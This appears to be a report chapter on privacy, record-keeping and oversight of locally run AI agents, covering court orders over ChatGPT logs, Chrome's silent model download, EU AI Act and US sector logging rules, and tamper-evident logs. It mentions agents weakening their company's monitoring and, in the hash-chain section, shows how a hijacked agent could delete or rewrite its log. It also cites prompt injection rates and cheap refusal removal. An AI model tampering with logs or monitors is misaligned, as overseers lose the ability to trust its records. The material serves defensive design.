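In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations deleted by users, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as developers without a zero-data-retention agreement, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had stored none of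 their data.

OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The company still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the news organisations had named, wherever the users were.

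The parties also fought over which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The plaintiffs asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

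In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI objected that courts don't let people who sue Google search the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users regardless of relevance. Judge Stein accepted that users had a privacy interest, but found that Judge Wang had "adequately balanced" it against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Even conversations that reproduced no articles could help test OpenAI's fair use defence. A practical reason for refusing OpenAI's offer to run the search itself is that the other side couldn't check whether it had missed anything (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026).

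OpenAI had also relied on an earlier case about secret wiretaps. Judge Stein considered the privacy interest much weaker here because ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily and OpenAI had kept them lawfully. That reasoning would not apply to someone who runs a model on a laptop without sending their words to anyone.

In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently discovered them. The two production orders together cover 108 million conversations, close to the number the plaintiffs first requested.

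| Order | Conversations | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve, May to September 2025 | Those OpenAI would otherwise have deleted | Excludes Enterprise, Edu and zero-retention customers |
| Produce, upheld January 2026 | 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024 | Excludes deleted and temporary chats, business plans and developers' traffic |
| Produce, March 2026 | 88 million from before the filter | Anonymous, with further privacy terms left for the parties to discuss |

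Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the 20 million logs as a random sample. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, so the sample is a tiny share, but a frequent user could easily be in it. If OpenAI picked one conversation in 1,000, a person with 1,000 eligible conversations would have a 63% chance that at least one was included (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The law firm Anderson Kill says it is unclear how well OpenAI removed identifying details. A patient who mentions a rare disease, a small town and an unusual job might be recognisable without a name. A strict confidentiality order limits who can use the logs.

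Deleting conversations can also get a provider into trouble. In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing its tools for searching them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A ruling on summary judgment was still pending in November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

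If these users had run models on their own laptops, orders to OpenAI would not have reached their conversations. A court can still make someone hand over files from a laptop, and a person who wipes the history after a lawsuit begins may be destroying evidence. But a plaintiff would have to pursue each person separately and could not collect millions of people's conversations from one company. Zero data retention gave customers of a hosted model much the same protection from these orders, because the risk came from the company storing their conversations.

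### What still leaves the device

An agent is useful largely because it acts on other systems, and those systems keep their own records. If a patient's fully local agent looks up the side effects of an HIV drug and then books an appointment, the search engine receives the name of the drug and the clinic receives the booking.

A hybrid system sends harder questions to a hosted model, and these may be the ones a patient most wants to keep private. To know what stays on the device, a user has to check the agent's tools, its fallback model and any telemetry the app sends to its developer.

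### Chrome's 4 GB download

Many people have a local model on their computer without asking for one. In That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* (May 2026), computer scientist Alexander Hanff described how Chrome installs Gemini Nano. He had created a new Chrome profile on April 23 for automated website testing, so no person had ever typed or clicked in it. Six days later, he found a 4 GB model there.

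The Mac's operating system keeps a file-change log that Chrome can't edit. The log shows that Chrome created the model's folder on the afternoon of April 24 and moved the finished model into place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Chrome's own files showed that it had also measured the Mac's graphics memory and rated its performance. Hanff argued that the same switch in Chrome's code started the download and made the on-device AI settings visible, so users couldn't refuse the download beforehand.

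Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* confirmed part of this. Its reporter found the file on one Mac, deleted it, and saw it return several minutes later. A second Mac and a colleague's laptop didn't have it, which suggests Google wasn't sending the model to every machine at once.

Google replied that Chrome had offered Gemini Nano since 2024, that the model supports scam detection and developer tools without sending data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes it if the device runs short of resources. In February, Google had begun rolling out a setting that removes the model and prevents further downloads. Hanff had missed this setting, so he exaggerated how hard the file was to remove. His complaint about consent still stands, since people can use the setting only if they know the model is there.

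Google has since documented that Chrome needs about 20 GB of free space before it will download the models, although they still take up about 4 GB, as Kerns (2026) reported in August in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*. Hanff also estimated that delivering the model once would cause 6,000 to 60,000 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent emissions, but his range assumes anywhere from 100 million to one billion devices, and Google doesn't publish the actual number.

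Hanff's main legal argument relies on Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners. Under this rule, a company needs consent before it stores information on someone's device or reads information already there, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the person has explicitly requested. In Planet49 (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data, so Google could break it even if it received no prompts from users.

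Deciding what is strictly necessary is hard. Hanff says Chrome works without the model. Google could answer that protection from scams is part of the browser people chose to install. While installing the model, Chrome installed an updated list of revoked security certificates, and few people would want a consent request for that. The model is harder to defend as routine maintenance because it is large and also powers optional features such as help with writing.

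No regulator appears to have acted on the download so far. Enforcement is slow, so this is only weak evidence that the download was lawful. According to Gibson Dunn, the French data protection authority fined two companies in a retail group a total of €7 million in October 2026 for using a tracker in their mobile app without consent. It had inspected the app in March 2024. That case was also easier, because the tracker collected people's browsing data, whereas a stored model collects nothing by itself.

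Chrome's labels may cause more practical harm to privacy than the file does. Hanff points out that the address bar shows a button called "AI Mode", which sends queries to Google's servers instead of using the local model. A person who had heard about the download could easily type something private there, believing it would stay on the laptop.

That Privacy Guy also reported that Google had removed a promise from Chrome's settings page that Chrome's local models work "without sending your data to Google servers". Hanff suggested that the promise had been false, that Google planned to start sending data, or that its lawyers no longer wanted to defend the wording. Google's May 2025 description of Chrome's scam detection at least partly fits the first explanation. For users with enhanced protection, the local model reads a suspicious page and extracts warning signs, which Chrome sends to Google's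 Safe Browsing service for a verdict.

Websites may be able to exploit the model too. In October, Hanff (2026) claimed that about 30% of 100 leading English-language sites were using Chrome's AI interface for advertising, fingerprinting (recognising a device by its particular features), or both, without the consent that EU law requires. His short post gives no method, so the figure needs checking. Fingerprinting this way is plausible because Chrome installs the model only on fairly powerful machines, so its availability reveals something about the hardware to any site that can check for it.

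### Claude Desktop's browser bridge

Hanff had already made a similar complaint about Anthropic in April 2026. That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* describes a configuration file that the Claude Desktop app placed in folders for seven browsers. He repeated the finding on a Mac that had only two of those browsers. The file allows any of three browser extensions to start a helper program, which runs outside the browser's sandbox with the user's permissions. Claude Desktop's logs recorded 31 installations of the file. Hanff concluded that the app rewrites the files each time it starts, so deleting them has no lasting effect.

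Hanff calls the bridge spyware, but he found no evidence that it had collected anything. The helper does nothing until one of the extensions calls it, and he had installed none of them. The security company Malwarebytes (2026) was more measured, noting that the mechanism is standard in Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome and many other browsers. But it agreed that Claude Desktop gives attackers another target on every machine where it writes the file, which it does without asking the user.

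The danger grows once someone installs the extension, because Claude can then act on any site where the user is signed in. When Anthropic launched Claude for Chrome, it reported that prompt injection attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without defences and 11.2% with them. Since the product has the defences, one in nine is a fairer figure from those tests than Hanff's estimate of about one in four.

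Anthropic does not appear to have answered Hanff publicly. It could resolve most of his complaint by adding the file only after a user installs the extension, and only for that browser.

In both disputes, the strongest evidence concerned what companies put on people's machines. Hanff recorded no private conversation leaving either machine. He objected that the companies treated the machines as theirs to configure. A provider that installed a misuse detector on people's laptops would face the same objection, and it would be asking considerably more of users if the detector also reported what it found.

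### Scanning on the device

Apple has already tried to introduce a detector of this kind. In August 2021, it announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would turn each photo into a hash, a short code that stays the same if someone resizes the picture, and compare it with a list based on hashes from child-safety organisations. Apple would learn nothing from a single match, but after about 30, its staff could view low-resolution copies of the matching photos and report the account. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

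Within weeks, researchers extracted a version of the hashing software from iOS and produced different pictures with the same hash. Apple said this was not the final version and that it had other safeguards. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and 12 other security researchers argued against such systems. They said that software that looks for abuse images can look for anything else on its list. A government could demand that Apple add pictures from a protest, and phone owners would have no good way to find out. Scanning on a phone can also reach files that the owner has never shared. Criminals could study the scanner on their own phones and alter pictures to get past it, while ordinary people would still face the added security risk.

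Child-safety advocates reply that each new copy of an abuse image harms the child in it again, and that Apple's design revealed nothing about photos that didn't match. They also point out that Apple finds very little of this material. In 2023, it sent 267 reports to the US clearing house, while Google sent nearly 1.5 million. Levy and Robinson, two technical directors in British intelligence, argued in 2022 that scanning on the device could be safe in many situations. In December 2024, a survivor of abuse sued Apple for dropping the plan.

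The EU has had the same argument over its proposed regulation on child sexual abuse. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order messaging companies to detect abuse material, which for encrypted messages would in practice have meant scanning on the device. The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025, member states agreed on a version that would drop compulsory scanning and make permanent a temporary exemption that let companies scan voluntarily. Parliament and the member states then had to negotiate a final text.

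Misuse of a local agent would be harder to detect than a known photo. A request for help with fraud has no fixed wording, so a classifier would have to judge new text. If 100 million devices each ran ten sessions a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless session in 10,000, it would report about 100,000 innocent sessions a day. A provider could also widen the definition of misuse with an ordinary software update, which makes the researchers' worry about expanding lists more serious here.

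Apple did release a milder feature from the same 2021 announcement. Its Messages app can blur a nude picture sent to a child and show a warning, without notifying Apple. Like the guardrails on Apple's on-device models, this feature preserves the privacy of on-device processing and may discourage casual misuse, but it alerts nobody when someone persists.

### Employers reading prompts

Employees may mind an employer's monitoring more than a provider's, because the employer can promote or dismiss them. Prompts also reveal far more than the process records that security software normally collects. Those records might show that an employee started an agent at 11:40, while her prompt might show that she wanted help with a letter about her pregnancy or a complaint against her manager.

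Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for collecting telemetry about employees and may collect only what its purpose requires. Consent rarely works as the basis, because employees can't easily refuse. Employers therefore tend to rely on their legitimate interests, which they have to weigh against employees' rights.

The European Court of Human Rights set out a similar test in Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), the case of an engineer whose employer had read his private chat messages. The court asked whether the employer had warned him in advance, how much it had read and why, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. It ruled that Romania had failed to protect his privacy.

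The least intrusive way to monitor agents depends on what the employer wants to find. An employer looking for unapproved agents doesn't need to read prompts. Canale and Soulis designed their detector not to read content, and to record that the user has acknowledged its notice so that monitoring is never secret. Software on the laptop can stop staff from leaking passwords by checking prompts and blocking any that contain one, without sending a copy to anyone.

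Reconstructing an attack does require the text, but it is hard to judge how much of it an employer needs to save. An employer could collect only metadata, as Cowork's export does by default, and start saving text after an alert. But the prompt that explains the alert usually comes before it, so investigators may need some text saved in advance, though perhaps not much. At 10,000 sessions a day, Uber's 13 months of records would cover about four million sessions, nearly all harmless.

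An employer that stores messages must also properly handle requests from the people who wrote them. Gibson Dunn describes a dispute over an employer's access to messages in which the Danish data protection authority criticised the reasons given to an employee for a refusal as too general.

Heavy monitoring may also make staff more secretive. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 61% of employees said they had avoided revealing when they used AI. Some may have worried about breaking a rule or about what colleagues would think. If employers read every prompt, staff would have another reason to switch to a personal phone.

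### A patient, a bank employee and a fraudster

A patient who asks a local model about an HIV test gains a lot of privacy, and others lose almost nothing. A cloud provider's servers would have held a sensitive record that might leak or end up in a lawsuit, and its classifiers would have found no misuse in the conversation. The main risk is to the patient, because a model small enough for a phone is more likely to get medical facts wrong, and a wrong answer could do more harm than a leaked question. A personal device is also safer than a work laptop, where an employer may be able to read prompts.

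A bank employee who asks an agent to summarise loan applications is handling applicants' confidential information. Running the model on the bank's laptops protects that information from a breach at the provider, but it also means the bank can no longer get transcripts from the provider. The bank still has to be able to discover that an employee used the agent to look up a neighbour's debts. Because it manages the laptops, it can keep its own records and recover most of the lost oversight with some expense and effort. Those records protect applicants, so the bank can justify monitoring these employees more closely than employees who handle no customer data, provided that staff know about the monitoring.

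Someone planning fraud gets the same protection as the patient, which harms the fraud's victims. If the group with 200 laptops writes its payment reminders locally, no provider can link them to one another. Compulsory scanning in mainstream apps might catch careless fraudsters, and there seem to be many of them, judging by the attackers who left their own logs exposed. A careful fraudster could avoid scanning by downloading an open-weight model and a runtime without a scanner, but the patient's and the bank employee's prompts would still be scanned. The bank that receives the payments is better placed to stop the fraud, because it can detect 5,000 firms paying the same new account and doesn't need to read anyone's health questions to do so.

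## Legal duties to keep records, and who holds the logs

The bank in the last example can record what its employees' agents do, but the EU AI Act would require it to keep logs only for some uses. The Act's logging duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include software for judging people's creditworthiness or sorting job applications. An agent that scores loan applicants is probably high-risk, while one that only summarises their paperwork may not be. A coding assistant isn't high-risk just because it can run commands on a laptop. A program that writes payment reminders isn't high-risk either, so these duties would not apply to the fraudsters' 200 laptops.

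The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. A provider may be an app company that built its product on another company's model. A deployer is any person or organisation using the system professionally, such as the bank. Chan and colleagues used "deployer" for the company that runs an agent as a service, which is closer to the Act's provider.

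Under Article 25, a bank that uses a general-purpose agent to score loan applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it didn't intend to, and the original company stops being that system's provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the original company to help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers were not to turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that includes this restriction in its terms could therefore leave the bank to work out the logging by itself.

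### What each article requires, and from when

| Article | Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can log events | Provider, in practice | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control | Provider | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| 26(6) | Keep the logs under its control | Deployer | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
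| 72 | Monitor the system after sale | Provider | August 2, 2026 |
| 73 | Report serious incidents | Provider | August 2, 2026 |

The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's three logging articles. They now apply from December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the start of incident reporting. But the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until December 2027.

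If a provider puts a system on the market before the logging duties begin, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to "technically allow" automatic logging throughout its life. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Other systems must log events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system's operation, which leaves a lot to the provider's judgment.

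*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls would not be enough, because many serious failures come from how people delegate to a system and check its work. Such a log might show that a recruiter accepted an agent's ranking of candidates but not whether she looked at any applications herself. This would be a demanding reading of Article 12, which does not mention delegation.

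### One recruitment app on three laptops

Suppose a company sells an app that ranks job applicants. The model, the agent loop and the logs are all on the user's laptop, and the company receives no data. The app is high-risk because its purpose is recruitment, so the company has to build in logging.

According to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, the company must keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same condition for deployers. Data-protection law can change the period, and banks keep these logs with the records financial law already requires.

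A recruitment agency that runs the app on a laptop it manages clearly has a duty to keep the logs, because it is a deployer and can collect the files. It would also have to check the app's settings, since a program that deletes its history after 30 days, as Claude Code does by default, would destroy the logs about five months too early.

If a recruiter runs the app on her own laptop for the agency's work, the agency's duty depends on what "control" means. The agency may have a right under her contract to demand the files but no technical means of getting them. If the agency never approved the app, it could also argue that it isn't a deployer, because it wasn't using the system "under its authority".

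Now suppose a parent uses the app at home to choose a babysitter. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from deployers' obligations, and this use probably qualifies. Article 19 doesn't require the app company to keep the logs either, because the company can't access them. The parent's laptop may hold a complete record of why the app rejected each applicant, but the parent can delete it without breaking the Act's logging rules.

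A broader reading of "control" would close this gap. The app company decided where the logs go and how long the program keeps them, and it could have designed the app to upload a copy. Article 12 requires logs partly so that the company can monitor its product after sale, so it would be odd if the company could avoid keeping them by changing where the program saves them.

But every provider designs its own logging, so if design were enough to give control, all providers would control all their logs and the condition in Article 19 would have no effect. A recital in the Digital Omnibus also weakly supports a narrower meaning. It gives "a platform or a web interface" as examples of how providers keep effective control, but it concerns control over systems, not logs, and applies to a different rule, the Act's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Uploading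 logs from people's laptops could also require their consent under the ePrivacy rules that Hanff invoked against Chrome.

The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail, though courts haven't ruled on it because the duty doesn't apply yet. Even under that reading, a company that can fetch or delete the logs remotely would have to keep them. The words "to the extent" also allow for divided control, so the provider of a hybrid agent would have to keep the server's logs even if it couldn't reach the laptop's. Unfortunately, a company can therefore reduce its legal duties by leaving the logs on the device.

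### Incidents that never reach the provider

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. This data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, so a provider could use complaints, surveys and its own tests without ever receiving a session log. This keeps the duty workable for local software, but a provider that relies on complaints gets the same skewed sample that Apple gets from developers.

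The deadlines for reporting an incident start only once somebody notices it. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives a provider at most 15 days after it, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of a serious incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities, but the parent at home has no such duty.

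Suppose the recruitment app tends to reject babysitters with foreign names, and 5,000 parents each use it to choose among six applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity as a reportable infringement, but only if it interferes significantly with rights on a large scale. No parent could recognise a pattern from six applicants. The evidence is spread across 5,000 laptops and the company has none of it, so the 15-day reporting period may never begin.

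Under the same draft, changing log files may count as altering the system, which a provider must not do during an investigation before informing the authorities. The rule would stop the app company from changing its own logs, but not a parent from deleting the only copy. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written by the privacy think tank FPF after the Omnibus passed, reports that the Commission had not yet published the final guidance.

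The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order companies under its supervision to retain data. The office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Like the order that made OpenAI keep ChatGPT logs, such an order can preserve only what the company holds, not logs it never received.

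### General-purpose models and downloaded weights

The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which most agents use. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

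A developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it, reduce its risks, keep it secure, and track and report serious incidents. These duties do not require the developer to log users' sessions. They apply to open-weight models too, even after people download the weights. But the developer then has no access to the prompts and outputs that would help it find an incident.

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) partly allows for this. Its safety and security chapter suggests looking for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and making it easier for users to report incidents. The developer of an open-weight model can do all of this. It would learn of the attacks that Talos or Unit 42 publicised, but not of an attack whose victim never found out which model was involved.

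*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) notes that a cloud company running an open-weight model still receives usage data, but that collecting this data from many people who run the model on their own hardware would be difficult.

People who modify a downloaded model rarely take on a model developer's legal duties. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes far less than that, so someone who removes the safeguards may have none of those duties, although other laws still apply to how they use the modified model.

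A business that builds a high-risk system on an open-weight model has a somewhat stronger position. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. It exempts makers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models. In principle, the recruitment app's maker could ask the model's developer for such an agreement. It might get help with testing or documentation, but the developer would have no session logs to share.

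### A nurse and a broker

Industry-specific US rules can apply to local agents more directly, because they depend on the data or business involved, not on whether the system is high-risk.

Suppose a nurse exports 200 patients' records to a clinic laptop and asks a fully local agent to find which patients are overdue for a blood test. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires the clinic to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic patient information, which now include the laptop. The clinic must also regularly review records such as audit logs.

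HIPAA doesn't list the events to record or mention prompts. The clinic's patient-record system would probably log the export. EDR might show that the agent opened the exported file, but not which of the 200 patients it looked up or why. The clinic has to judge whether these records are adequate, given the risks. The rule requires the clinic to keep its policies and other required documentation for six years, but it doesn't expressly mention raw audit logs.

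Running the model locally also removes a second party with legal duties. A company that hosts a model and receives a clinic's patient data generally becomes the clinic's "business associate" and must meet the Security Rule itself. A developer whose model runs on the clinic's laptop receives no patient data, so it generally has no such obligation. Patient data then reaches fewer companies, but only the clinic is required to record what happens to it.

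A broker might ask a local agent to email 30 clients recommending a bond. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires the brokerage to keep, for at least three years, the business communications it sends or receives, with the first two years' storage in an easily accessible place. If the emails go through the firm's mail server, the firm can keep them as it does any other email.

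The prompt is harder to classify because it goes from the broker to a program on the same laptop, so it may not count as a communication the firm sent. The firm's records could then prove what the clients read, but not that the broker had told the agent to leave out the bond's risks.

Rule 17a-4 also requires the firm either to store electronic records so that nobody can rewrite or erase them, or to keep an audit trail of every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible. An agent's plain text history on a laptop meets neither standard. If the prompts count as records, the firm would have to copy them into a system that complies. Even in that system, a change made by an agent using the broker's account could appear under the broker's name.

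If the agent sends the recommendation through WhatsApp on the broker's own phone, the brokerage still has to keep it. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because it had not preserved messages staff sent about business on personal devices. Under the AI Act, a company can cite its lack of control over a log, but a US brokerage can't, so it has to find a way to record business on these devices or prevent staff from using them for business.

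The J.P. Morgan case also shows that a legal duty to keep records does not guarantee that a firm keeps them. The rule made the firm responsible throughout, yet the SEC found that the failures lasted from at least January 2018 to November 2020. Legal texts can establish who must keep an agent's logs, but only inspections, audits and enforcement cases can reveal whether anyone keeps or reads them.

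### What a US federal law could reach

No federal law yet regulates frontier AI the way these sector rules regulate clinics and brokers, though members of Congress have proposed such laws. A law aimed at the companies that develop models would not by itself require anyone to keep a log on a laptop.

If such a law required approval before release, it could matter most for open-weight models, because developers can't recall them afterwards. That would be true only if the law covered the publication of weights. If the law made developers liable for harm, it would be harder to enforce against open-weight developers. Someone harmed by an agent on a stranger's laptop would first have to prove which model the agent was running, and the stranger may have the only record.

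## Designs for trustworthy records that stay on the device

If the only record of what a harmful agent did is on a stranger's laptop, it helps the victim only if the stranger couldn't have changed it unnoticed. Engineers can make a log on someone's own machine hard to alter while keeping its contents on that machine. They can also measure how often something happens across many machines without reading what any one person wrote. Companies already use most of these methods on ordinary computers and phones, though rarely to monitor AI agents.

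### Which process writes the log

A hijacked agent can edit its own session history whatever the file format, because it has the user's permissions. It helps to have a different process write the log, under an account whose files the agent can't change. On Windows, for example, a system service writes the security event log, and a user's programs can trigger entries but can't edit them. An administrator can clear the whole log, but Windows then records which account cleared it. Many developers are administrators on their own laptops, so an agent may need only one careless approval to get administrator rights.

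The logging process should also observe actions directly. A system service can record that a program opened a file, whatever the agent reports. It can't observe the user's request this way, because prompt text normally comes from the agent loop, which a user can modify. The separate account would also have to protect the logging software and its settings, since OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring without needing to edit an old log.

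### Windows agent accounts

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) states the principle that agents must produce logs of their activities, and that Windows should be able to verify those activities with a "tamper-evident audit log". Another goal is for anyone checking to be able to tell an agent's actions from the user's. It doesn't specify how the log would work, who would hold it or for how long.

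Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks and types in Windows apps. The agent runs under its own standard account, so Windows can attribute its actions to it. If the broker in the earlier example used such an agent, a changed record would appear under the agent's name instead of hers. As of December 2025, the feature was in preview and off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on.

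In *Preparing for what's next* (2025), Microsoft promised that administrators could observe these accounts with their existing event log tools. For tools that agents reach through MCP, Windows adds a proxy that can audit the traffic. Researchers at Origin took the Windows component apart and found telemetry covering every interaction between MCP clients and servers, which is some outside evidence for the auditing claim. They also found a database of users' consent decisions. Neither finding shows that the records are tamper-evident, and commands an agent runs directly in a shell don't pass through an MCP proxy.

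Coding agents run many such commands, and they may not have their own accounts. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent as running in the user's session, where Windows can tag its processes to show that an agent started them. In June 2026, Microsoft previewed two ways to contain agents with Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Session isolation gives the agent a separate account and attributes everything it does to that account. Process isolation is lighter and keeps the agent in the user's environment. Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents because it responds faster, and GitHub Copilot CLI has adopted it.

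*Microsoft Execution Containers*, an October 2026 post by the company, argues that an agent "cannot be its own security authority", so the agent can't change the policy that limits it. The same argument applies to logs. But the post said only that Microsoft would "soon" use Entra, its sign-in service, to separate agents' activity from users'. In November, Microsoft announced controls that restrict a risky agent without affecting the employee's own access, which requires distinguishing the agent from the employee. The company doesn't appear to have released the tamper-evident log.

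Under another of Microsoft's principles, administrators and the system itself should have no special access to an agent, because the agent acts for its owner. An employer could then read in the event log what the agent's account did, but might have no right to inspect the agent's memory or conversations.

### A hash chain with four entries

A tamper-evident log usually relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing one character of the text gives a very different code, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code is computed by hashing the previous code and the new entry together.

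Real logs often use SHA-256, whose codes are 64 characters long, but a much weaker rule can show how the chain works. The rule gives each entry a number, adds that number to the previous value, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User asks for invoice totals | 11 | (0 + 11)² = 121 | 121 |
| 2. Agent saves a script | 25 | (121 + 25)² = 21,316 | 316 |
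| 3. Script uploads forty files | 40 | (316 + 40)² = 126,736 | 736 |
| 4. Agent emails the totals | 42 | (736 + 42)² = 605,284 | 284 |

Suppose the hijacked agent changes entry 3 to "Script reads forty files", whose number is 33. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets (316 + 33)² = 121,801, so the value should be 801, but the log has 736. Continuing from 801 gives 649 for entry 4, where the log has 284. The first mismatch, at entry 3, shows where the edit begins.

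An attacker can avoid this problem by deleting entries 3 and 4, which leaves a valid two-entry log with the values 121 and 316. The attacker can also change entry 3 and recalculate the values from that point on, which gives another valid chain of 121, 316, 801 and 649. Switching to SHA-256 would not stop either attack, because anyone can calculate a hash.

An outside party such as the employer can detect both if the laptop occasionally sends it a checksum. After entry 4, the laptop sends the number of entries (4) and the latest value (284). The shortened log has no fourth entry, and the rewritten one ends in 649 instead of 284. The employer receives none of the invoices. A SHA-256 value takes up 32 bytes, so 7,200 laptops, as many as Uber monitors, would send about 33 MB a day in total if each sent one value every ten minutes.

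Entries that are easy to guess need extra protection. If an entry can only be "approved" or "refused", someone who knows the rest of the log could hash both versions and see which one matches the checksum. The laptop can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry and keeping that number secret. The timing of checksums can also reveal when a person is working, unless the laptop sends them on a fixed schedule.

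If a device sends out a checksum of its log every ten minutes, a hijacked agent can still rewrite anything logged since the last one. The logging system in many versions of Linux offers a partial alternative that needs less outside contact. It can seal its log at intervals with a secret key, then derive a new key and destroy the old one, so an attacker who breaks in later can't forge the earlier seals. The feature is optional, and someone has to keep the verification key on another device.

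None of this brings back a deleted entry. If a user wipes the laptop, the employer can prove that four entries existed but can't tell what they contained. The employer could discipline the user for wiping it. If the laptop belonged to a stranger, the police would have less evidence, because probably nobody would have received a checksum from it.

### What hardware attestation can prove

Hardware attestation can help show that the right program wrote the log, which a hash chain doesn't show. It uses a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which Windows 11 requires. As the laptop starts, each piece of software hashes the next before running it, and the chip combines each hash with a running value, as in a hash chain. An employer's server then sends the laptop a new random number. The chip signs that number together with the running value, using a key that never leaves the chip,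 so the laptop can't reuse an earlier response. If the signed value matches the expected one, the laptop started with approved software, which could include a genuine logging service.

Microsoft is extending this kind of check with Windows baseline protection. Noureen reports in *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (2026) that it combines several core defences into one security state, which organisations can verify with hardware-backed attestation. Noureen says it is in preview and Burgerhout says it is in private preview, so most companies can't use it yet. It checks the condition of Windows but doesn't verify that an agent's log is true.

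This check would miss the altered helper module in the invoice task. The module is an ordinary file that the script loads long after the laptop starts, so its hash never reaches the chip. Attestation also can't rule out that an attacker took over approved software while it was running, or that the agent loop gave the logging service false tool results. And it covers only one machine, so an employee could do the forbidden work on another.

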